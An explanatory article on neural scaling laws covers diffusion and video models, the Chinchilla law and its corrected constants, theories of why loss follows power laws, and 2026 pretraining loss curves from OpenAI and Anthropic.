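Researchers have fitted formulas that predict an image model's loss from its size and training. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) reports an image test in which one such formula predicted a loss of 0.641 for a model with 1.07 billion parameters. The actual loss was 0.634, an error of about 1.2%. The percentage is small because most of the loss, 0.618, is a floor that scaling cannot reduce under the formula. Above that floor, the predicted loss was 0.023 and the actual loss was 0.016, so the formula overestimated the reducible part by almost half.

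The most thorough study so far comes from the company Luma AI. Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Abra*, trained diffusion transformers with between 60 million and 2 billion parameters, using from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Apart from the smallest model, which they excluded as an outlier, their results fit a curve of this form:

loss = A × C^(−α) + β

C is the training compute, β is the floor, and A and α are fitted numbers. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion.

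They also estimated the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. It was about 200 image tokens per parameter, whereas the usual rule for text is 20. An image-generation model with 2 billion parameters would therefore need 400 billion image tokens, or about 390 million images at 1,024 tokens each. By the compute rule for language models, training would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixtieth of GPT-3's total. An image token here is a patch of 16 × 16 pixels and may carry less useful information than a piece of a word, so the tenfold difference from text doesn't show that image models learn less efficiently.

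At the same compute, training a smaller image model on twice the optimal number of tokens per parameter raised the loss by less than 0.5%, a smaller increase than for text models. Training a large image model on too little data was far more harmful. Developers who want a generator that is cheap to run therefore have good reason to keep it small and train it for longer.

Liang and colleagues found that parameters should grow faster than data as compute increases. Chickering and colleagues later found that both should grow at the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go into ten times the parameters and ten times the data. *Chimera* (2026) found nearly equal growth for images, but video favoured larger models, with a hundredfold increase in compute going into about 13 times the parameters and 7.5 times the data.

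The best split between model size and data also depends on what researchers measure. Low loss alone doesn't guarantee good pictures. Chickering and colleagues found that lowering FID required data to grow faster than the model, while matching pictures to captions better required the model to grow faster than the data. None of their models had more than 2 billion parameters.

### Video models and untrained tasks

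GPT-2 learned some French from English web pages, although OpenAI hadn't set out to teach it translation. A large video model has shown something similar. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on visual tasks it hadn't been trained to do. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. For a maze, the instruction was to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one.

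In a study covering 18,384 videos, Veo 3 solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes when given ten attempts at each, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. Veo 3 could also outline the objects in a photograph, though less accurately than specialized programs. On edge detection, its best of ten attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialized system. Veo 3 completed visual analogies that involved changing an object's colour or size, but did worse than chance when the object had to be rotated or reflected.

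Some of this ability may come from a language model that Google's system uses to rewrite the user's instructions before they reach Veo. The researchers think this explains Veo's success at Sudoku. It is less likely to explain Veo's success at mazes and several other key tasks, because they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, could not reliably solve those from the image alone. Gemini did beat Veo 3 on small mazes written out as text.

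The results depend heavily on wording and repeated attempts. On one symmetry task, results from the best and worst instructions differed by 64 percentage points. Veo 3 also separated objects better against a green background than a white one, possibly because green screens are common in video. The study is good evidence that training on video can produce general visual skills, but weaker evidence about size, because it compares two commercial products without isolating the effect of parameter count.

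### Image generators in 2026

Image generation is now a standard part of general-purpose assistants. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026). The largest companies publish little about the size of their generators, but the models with downloadable weights that Hu and colleagues tested range from 600 million to 20 billion parameters. Most of these use transformers, while Imagen and the early versions of Stable Diffusion used an older design called a U-Net.

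The tests that exposed earlier models' weaknesses have become too easy. On GenEval, which checks simple requests about objects, colours and positions, the best score rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) warns that rankings on such tests can differ greatly from people's preferences. GenOlympiad was designed to be harder, and its results show which difficulties remain. The table gives the percentage of pictures that met every hard requirement.

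| Type of prompt | Nano Banana Pro (Google) | GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | FLUX.2 dev (downloadable) | GPT-6 Astra (writes code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the picture | 41.5% | 30.4% | 1.4% | 65.4% |
| Quantity and precision | 17.1% | 13.2% | 1.4% | 40.8% |
| Space and perspective | 11.2% | 18.4% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| Physical consistency | 13.1% | 8.1% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| All nine categories | 23.9% | 14.9% | 3.5% | 40.5% |

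Writing text in images has improved most. The prompts now include a page with 12 rhyming lines, whereas Parti had trouble with short signs. Counting has improved too, but exact large numbers, such as 35 objects, are still difficult. Spatial relations remain a serious weakness. In a typical failure, the prompt asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun, and the model produces a beautifully lit picture with the needle pointing elsewhere. Because Hu and colleagues chose prompts that models find hard, these scores are weak evidence of how often ordinary requests fail.

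Successive OpenAI image models scored 5.2%, 6.0%, 10.2% and 14.9% on the full test. Size made little difference between two downloadable FLUX.2 klein models, which both scored 2.9% with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model, scored highest by writing a program to draw each picture instead of using an image model. A program can place exactly 35 objects by counting them, though the results looked less attractive. In 2022, Yu and colleagues similarly pointed out that WordsEye, a rule-based program from 2001, could handle counting, position and absence precisely while Parti could not.

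Badly drawn hands were the best-known fault of early image generators, but GenOlympiad has no separate category for them. Imagen had trouble with people in general. Judges comparing an Imagen picture with a real photograph chose Imagen's as the more realistic 39.5% of the time, and 43.9% when the researchers left out captions that mentioned people.

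## Why do more parameters and data make a better generator?

Extra parameters let a network store more of the patterns in its training data, and extra data reveals patterns that don't show up in a smaller sample. In language models, the loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters or data increase. Short formulas fit these curves well enough to guide expensive training decisions, but researchers still disagree about why the curves have this shape.

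### The first scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the amount of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When data was plentiful, the loss depended on the number of parameters, N:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

When a large model had limited data, the loss depended on the number of tokens, D:

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

These formulas are power laws, so doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size. Going from one million to two million parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and so does going from one billion to two billion. The loss keeps falling as models grow, but each further 5% cut requires doubling the number of parameters again.

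The number of parameters mattered much more than their arrangement. A model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers.

These laws can't hold at every scale, because they allow the loss to fall to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. They also conflict with each other at large scales. Kaplan and colleagues noted that at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the law for compute predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows, so the laws must break down by that point.

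### The Chinchilla law

DeepMind researchers later fitted a formula with a floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They proposed this law:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **E** is the loss of a perfect predictor. After "I really like", even a perfect predictor couldn't be sure that the next word is "chocolate".
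- **A/N^α** is the extra loss from having only N parameters. Even with unlimited training, a small network can't represent every pattern.
- **B/D^β** is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The network sees a limited sample of text and makes a limited number of adjustments.

People call this the Chinchilla law, after a model built to test it. The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a figure and refitted the law.

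| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

There were two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. One clue was that the published uncertainties were far too small, since margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

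The new constants are uncertain too, especially B, whose standard error is 1,293. But they fit the recovered data much better, and the calculations below use them.

### How to split a fixed amount of compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Finding the best compromise from the law takes four steps.

1. The compute rule from earlier, C = 6 × N × D, means that D = C/(6N).
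2. Putting this into the law makes the loss above the floor equal to A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β. As N grows, the first term falls and the second rises.
3. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
4. Solving for N and D gives N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The condition in step 3 means that 1% more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as 1% more tokens. If one helped more, the developer could lower the loss further by shifting compute towards it.

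With the corrected constants, N grows as C^0.51 and D as C^0.49. Given ten times the compute, a model should therefore have about three times as many parameters and train on about three times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended more than five times the parameters and less than twice the tokens.

Under this law, with the best N and D, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.18, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore reduces it by about a third, and halving it takes nearly 50 times the compute.

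### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, the optimum under the corrected law is 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues reached a similar answer in 2022 by two other methods that didn't use the faulty constants. They compared the training curves of models of different sizes, and separately looked for the best size at each of nine compute levels. They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

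| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss from limited parameters, by the corrected law | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data, by the corrected law | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total predicted loss, including the floor | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Score on BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Score on LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

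By this calculation, most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from having too little data. Chinchilla's smaller parameter count raised its loss slightly, but the extra text lowered the loss by more. Chinchilla also outperformed GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on most tests, and its MMLU score was the one that beat the 2022 forecasts.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of size and data, because Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm and a slightly different tokenizer, and stored its parameters at higher precision. In smaller experiments, the new training setup alone clearly lowered the loss. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on the language-modelling scores than on tests such as MMLU, where they thought this overlap was less of a concern.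 They had only these two runs to compare at that scale.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Smaller models need less, which is a reason to keep a model small and train it for longer, as with image generators. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter.

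### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually reduce it during training. Kaplan and colleagues scheduled this reduction for long runs, so the learning rate had barely fallen in runs that stopped early.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They copied the 2020 setup as closely as they could, then corrected its features one after another. The table shows the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. An exponent of 0.5 means parameters and data should grow in equal proportion.

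| Training setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate reduction to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with no learning-rate reduction | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the network's last list of numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This takes a small share of the computation in a large model but most of it in the smallest models. Leaving the layer out of the count made small models appear to use much less computation than they did.

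The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate is still rising. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more than the ideal amount of training for many of the small models. These models needed extra text to get past it, which made it look as though data requirements hardly grew with compute.

The last correction mattered because the 2020 setup updated the model's parameters only once every half a million tokens or so. At that rate, a small model on a short run received only a few hundred updates.

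Reducing the learning rate properly made little difference to the best split between parameters and data, and the final setup matched Hoffmann and colleagues' result without reducing it. Their law was right, but their explanation of the disagreement was mostly wrong. The main problems all distorted the results for small models, which sit at one end of the curve, and this changed its slope. The faulty slope influenced the design of GPT-3 and several later models that had too many parameters for their data.

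### Larger models need fewer tokens

The Chinchilla law implies that a larger model can reach a given loss with less data. If the target loss is fixed, a smaller parameter term leaves room for a larger data term. The number of tokens needed is

D = (B / (target loss − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

The table applies this to a target of 2.0, about the loss that the corrected law predicts for Gopher.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
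|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Can't reach the target | – |
| 10 billion | 38 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 billion | 3.0 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| 70 billion | 620 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 1 trillion | 210 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

These figures illustrate the formula and are too uncertain to use as forecasts. A small error in E would greatly change the figure for 10 billion parameters. The pattern is more reliable, with the number of tokens falling all the way down the table while the compute falls and then rises. Data efficiency also improves ever more slowly, because even an unlimited number of parameters would leave the data term in place.

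Kaplan and colleagues recorded how much data models of different sizes needed to reach the same loss. A very large model needed almost 100 times less data than the smallest model that could get there. This comparison makes the saving look especially large because the smallest model is close to its limit and needs a huge amount of text for the final reduction in loss, like the 10-billion-parameter model in the table. The saving is much smaller between models that are both comfortably large enough. Going from 70 billion to 280 billion parameters saves about half the tokens.

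### How far the formula can be trusted

In the Chinchilla law, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this isn't quite true. Increasing parameters and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate terms allow. They raised the sum of the terms to an extra power, k:

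loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

They fitted both formulas to small models and used them to predict the results of three much larger ones. The average error was 5.2% with the original law and 0.7% with the new one. On a public set of training runs, the error for the largest models fell only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%. The original law is most accurate when parameters and data are roughly in balance, and least accurate for a large model trained on very little text or a small model trained on a lot of it.

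Extrapolation is a more serious problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of training runs for constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard method. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data, estimates of the compute needed for the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this spread arises because the standard method often misses the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

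The advice about splitting compute is more reliable than the forecasts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how various changes in the analysis affect the results and concluded that the advice is robust. Choosing the split is easier because it only requires knowing which of two terms shrinks faster. Predicting the compute needed to reach a much lower loss also requires an accurate value for the floor.

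### Why the loss follows a power law

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical explanation for any of their scaling laws. Three explanations have since received particular attention, and each fits part of the evidence.

#### Data on a low-dimensional surface

A photograph may contain millions of numbers, but a set of photographs of one face might differ only in the angle of the head, the lighting and the expression. Such photographs lie on a surface with only a few dimensions inside a space with millions. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) suggested in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that networks learn such surfaces and that extra parameters let them map the surfaces more finely.

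Suppose the surface has d dimensions and the network divides it into cells of side length s. Covering the surface takes about s^−d cells. If each cell uses a fixed number of parameters, the total number of parameters N is proportional to s^−d, so s is proportional to N^(−1/d). Common types of network approximate a curved function with flat pieces, one per cell. The error of a flat piece grows as s², and the squared error as s⁴. The loss above the floor is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d).

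This would explain why the improvement continues over such a wide range. With 20 dimensions, halving the length of each cell takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many parameters.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the idea by training small networks to imitate other networks, varying the number of inputs from 2 to 19 to control the dimension, d. The measured exponents closely matched 4/d, and results for simple image classifiers also supported the theory.

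Language models fit the theory poorly. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions, but the measured number was at least 90. This is consistent with the theory because 4/d is strictly a minimum for the exponent, but then the theory doesn't predict the actual value. The mismatch is worse with the Chinchilla exponent, which allows for a floor in the loss, as the theory requires, and implies only 11 or 12 dimensions.

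#### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge and skill, each of which it either has or lacks. Some, such as ending a sentence with a full stop, are useful constantly, while others, such as continuing a proof in an obscure branch of mathematics, are useful very rarely. The most useful ones reduce the loss most, so the network tends to learn them first.

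If skills are ranked by how often they help, and the frequency of the skill at rank k is proportional to k^−(α+1), the skills a model lacks after learning the first n contribute a loss proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the total number of parameters, N, so the loss above the floor falls as N^−α.

The researchers built an artificial task with this structure, made up of 500 subtasks that appeared with different frequencies. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether a particular set of three digits, each 0 or 1, contained an odd number of 1s. Performance on a single subtask improved abruptly once the network or its training set was large enough, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, following a power law. A steady fall in loss can therefore be the combined result of hundreds of sudden improvements on individual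 subtasks.

The pattern is less clear in real language. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens across seven models of different sizes from the Pythia family. On some tokens the loss fell suddenly at one size, but on most it fell in several stages. They suggested that most tokens depend on several skills. The average loss followed a power law for the first six models, but the seventh and largest deviated from it.

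The theory also predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1) if a network needs a minimum number of examples of each skill. The original Chinchilla constants give a prediction of 0.25, close to the published 0.28. The corrected constants match much less well, with a prediction of 0.26 and a fitted value of 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with the number of training steps. If the frequency of skills is proportional to 1/rank, the theory predicts that extra parameters won't reduce the loss at all, which is clearly wrong.

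#### Many features in few dimensions

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a concept such as "French" or "plural" corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. The model has to represent many more concepts than a list has numbers, so it uses directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. When one concept is active, it adds a little noise to the others.

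*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies this in a simple network that compresses its input and then tries to recover it. When the network represents far more features than it has dimensions, the loss is inversely proportional to the width, meaning the length of the lists. This is mostly because directions can overlap less in a wider space. The average squared overlap between two random directions is one divided by the width. How often each feature occurs hardly matters in this case. But when the network represents only the most common features, the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

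The effect is about the right size for real models. A transformer's parameter count N grows as layers × width², so it grows as width³ if developers increase depth and width in proportion. A loss that falls as 1/width then falls as N^(−1/3), close to Chinchilla's exponent of 0.35.

However, the calculation covers only errors in how the network represents features, not in how it combines them to predict a token. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) also points out that the original derivation treated all features alike. Without that assumption, the loss does depend on how often features appear in the data, because the network adapts to those frequencies.

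#### Does the power law come from the data?

These explanations belong to a wider dispute about where the power laws come from. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), the mainstream view is that loss follows power laws because the data already contains them. Language does contain them, since a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank (Zipf's law). *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) argues from Zipf's law to scaling laws by way of the rate at which new words appear as a text grows. On the newer view, power laws arise from general features of networks and training, so different data or designs would change the height of the curve but not its exponent.

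The best evidence that data matters comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much each additional token of context helps in predicting the next one. From these they calculated the exponent for data without adjusting any constants. Their predictions closely matched experiments with two types of transformer on simple stories and Wikipedia articles.

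According to Cagnetta and colleagues, no earlier theory had predicted the scaling exponents of a modern language model trained on real text. Their own theory covers only the case where data is limited, and it doesn't explain the exponent for parameters.

### Why spare parameters do little harm

Statisticians have traditionally warned against using too many parameters because doing so can cause overfitting. For example, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements, but it may swing wildly between them and predict an eleventh very badly.

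Large networks often avoid overfitting through an effect called double descent, which the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described in 2018. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak comes when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. At that point there is essentially one way to fit them all, including their noise, and it is usually far from smooth. A much larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and the usual training methods tend to find a smooth one.

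Kaplan and colleagues looked for a related peak at the point where the number of parameters matches the amount of data, and didn't find one. They stopped training when the loss on unseen text stopped improving, and they noted that the peak may appear only after far longer training than usual. With a fixed amount of text, larger models still reached a limit. Avoiding overfitting took about five times the data for every eightfold increase in parameters.

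Double descent only partly explains why larger language models generate better text. These models usually train on most passages only once or a few times, so they have little chance to memorize accidental details unless developers repeat the data many times. GPT-3 trained on more tokens than it had parameters, and Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

### From lower loss to wider ability

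Learning to predict text may produce wider abilities because text records the results of many kinds of thinking. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a conversation between two physicists, where predicting the next word requires a good deal of physics. As in Branwen's argument about addition, memorizing such text eventually becomes less efficient than learning what produced it.

Two measurements support this. Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on web pages and then tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss on this unfamiliar text fell along with the loss on web pages, so the models weren't just learning patterns specific to one source. DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with the same amount of compute, and Chinchilla, which had the lower loss, did better on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU.

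Critics can fairly object that a law for loss doesn't explain ability. The formula has no terms for skills such as arithmetic or physics, and it would fit just as well if all the improvement came from predicting spelling and punctuation. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this by comparing the trend to economic growth, whose smooth curve doesn't show which inventions produced it. Chinchilla had a lower overall loss than Gopher but scored lower in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

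Michaud and colleagues found that a model's average loss can differ greatly from its loss on a typical token. A loss close to zero was by far the most common result for a single token, but such tokens added little to the average. The average came mainly from tokens to which the models had given a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. Some of those tokens, such as a stranger's surname, may be impossible to guess.

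To forecast an ability from compute, a researcher therefore needs a second curve that the scaling laws don't supply, relating loss to scores on a test of that ability.

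## How much of the progress came from size, and how much from data and methods?

Size explains most of the differences between models that share the same data and design, such as the eight versions of GPT-3. It explains much less of the progress from one generation to the next, because developers also improved their data, their training methods and, from 2024, their use of reinforcement learning. Nobody can measure each factor's share exactly, because companies rarely reveal how large their models are and some methods help large models much more than small ones. But in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published several years of loss figures, which show how far ability can rise while loss stays the same.

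### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. All three are below the floor of 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla law, but that floor applies to ordinary text, and code is much easier to predict.

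If these are averages per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 40% and the mathematics model 47%. As with GPT-3's three-digit sums, an average over many easy tokens can hide a large improvement on rare, difficult ones, so the gain can look small even between models very different in ability. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

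These measurements leave out reinforcement learning and any benefit from letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers. They also don't show how OpenAI lowered the loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether a model improved because OpenAI used more training compute or better data and methods.

A lower loss doesn't always mean a more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves for transformers. Suppose one model's top guess is right 70% of the time. It gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, so its loss is 0.72. A second model is right 80% of the time and also gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 when it is right, but only 0.02 when it is wrong. Its loss is higher, at 1.19, even though it is right more often.

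### Why did the loss fall faster in 2026?

Two days after OpenAI released its figures, METR, an organisation that independently tests AI systems, analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

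Part of the change could come from the measurement. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the chart may not correct for this. OpenAI also admits that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that recent models train on more code and so would improve more on a code test than on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this with models whose weights anyone can download. Their losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection rose and fell together, so the choice of code probably doesn't explain much of the acceleration.

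OpenAI may also have been catching up after a long stall. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that Spud, a model from around March 2026, brought together two years of research. On this account, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then used computing capacity that was already available for a larger run. Gw criticises METR for leaving this possibility out and treats it as the default explanation, though not a proven one.

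Anthropic's figures offer a partial check. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' losses can't be compared directly, because each uses its own data and units, but the shapes of their curves can. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the fullest list of Anthropic's figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a rate of 0.043 a year since April.

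Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. This fits gw's view that much of OpenAI's acceleration was recovery from its own problems. The doubling at Anthropic suggests that pretraining also improved more widely, though that estimate uses only a few months of data and mixes models of different sizes.

### Separating better data from better models

A controlled experiment can separate the effects of data and methods, which published loss curves can't. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one publicly known training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the network's design, the starting values of its parameters, and the algorithm and learning rate for adjusting them. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, using up to 10¹⁹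 FLOP.

Loss was not a reliable way to rank these models, because a model tends to do well on text that resembles its own training data. The ranking instead used OLMES, which averages scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, so a model could reach the same score with about a twelfth of the compute. Better models made training 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent. A formula that added their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the newer datasets were useful even without the newer model recipes.

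The gain from data probably came from better text rather than more text. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP should train about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, according to the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, already had about 9 billion tokens, more than this run would need. Its text came from pages linked on Reddit, like GPT-2's training data. By 2025, datasets such as UltraFineWeb were selected from much larger collections of web pages by separate programs trained to pick out the text that most improved a model.

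These results may not apply to the largest models. GPT-3's training took about 30,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. Poor text does more harm to a small model, which has little capacity to spare, than to a large one, which can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that developers have to repeat it dozens of times. The problem is worse for leading models, which train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data so that they are cheaper to run.

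The tests also limit how far the result applies. Scores on easy multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of whether a change helps with a long proof or a large program. Some newer datasets also contain text selected for its effect on performance, so comparisons based on standard tests may overstate how good those datasets are.

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. Much of it was meant to make larger training runs possible, not to save compute on small ones. As networks grow, the adjustments to their parameters can become extremely large or vanish, and the chips can run out of memory. Mixture-of-experts designs, more stable starting values and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, helped overcome these limits. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures almost none of this benefit.

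*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-agent company Magic, reports a larger test in which a model matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model with downloadable weights, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Training took about half as much compute as GPT-3 and cost around $500,000. Measured by loss in bits per byte, the compute saving was 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematics problems.

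All of this test material is technical. If Magic's training data contained a larger share of such text than DeepSeek's, part of the advantage would come from that difference and might not carry over to novels or history, for example. Scale still helped within Magic's own method. Over four runs, each with about ten times the compute of the last, the loss on code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194.

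### Methods that work better at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the share of compute a better method saves can vary greatly with model size. Comparisons like these usually treat that share as fixed, such as half the compute at every size. An earlier estimate held that algorithms became 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

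The transformer explained most of the gap. Before it, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale. When they extended this trend to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

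A made-up example shows how a slightly steeper curve can have such a large effect. Suppose an old and a new design perform equally well at some small amount of compute, and let C be compute measured as a multiple of that amount. If the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.15 for the old design and C^−0.18 for the new one, the old design needs C^1.2 to match the new one at C, because 0.18/0.15 = 1.2.

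| Compute used by the new design | Compute the old design needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4-fold |
| 1 million | 16 million | 16-fold |
| 1 billion | 63 billion | 63-fold |

A researcher who tested both designs at the smallest scale would find no reason to prefer the new one. At the largest scale, the new design would save more than 98% of the compute. The saving requires both the design and the compute, so any split of the credit between them depends on the scale at which researchers measure it.

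Gundlach and colleagues found little of this scale-dependence in many other innovations. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so their 3.7-fold gain from better models leaves out the switch to transformers, which mattered most in the longer comparison.

### Ability can rise while loss stays flat

Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without improving the pretrained model it starts from. The table compares pretraining loss with a score that combines many benchmarks. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

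| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
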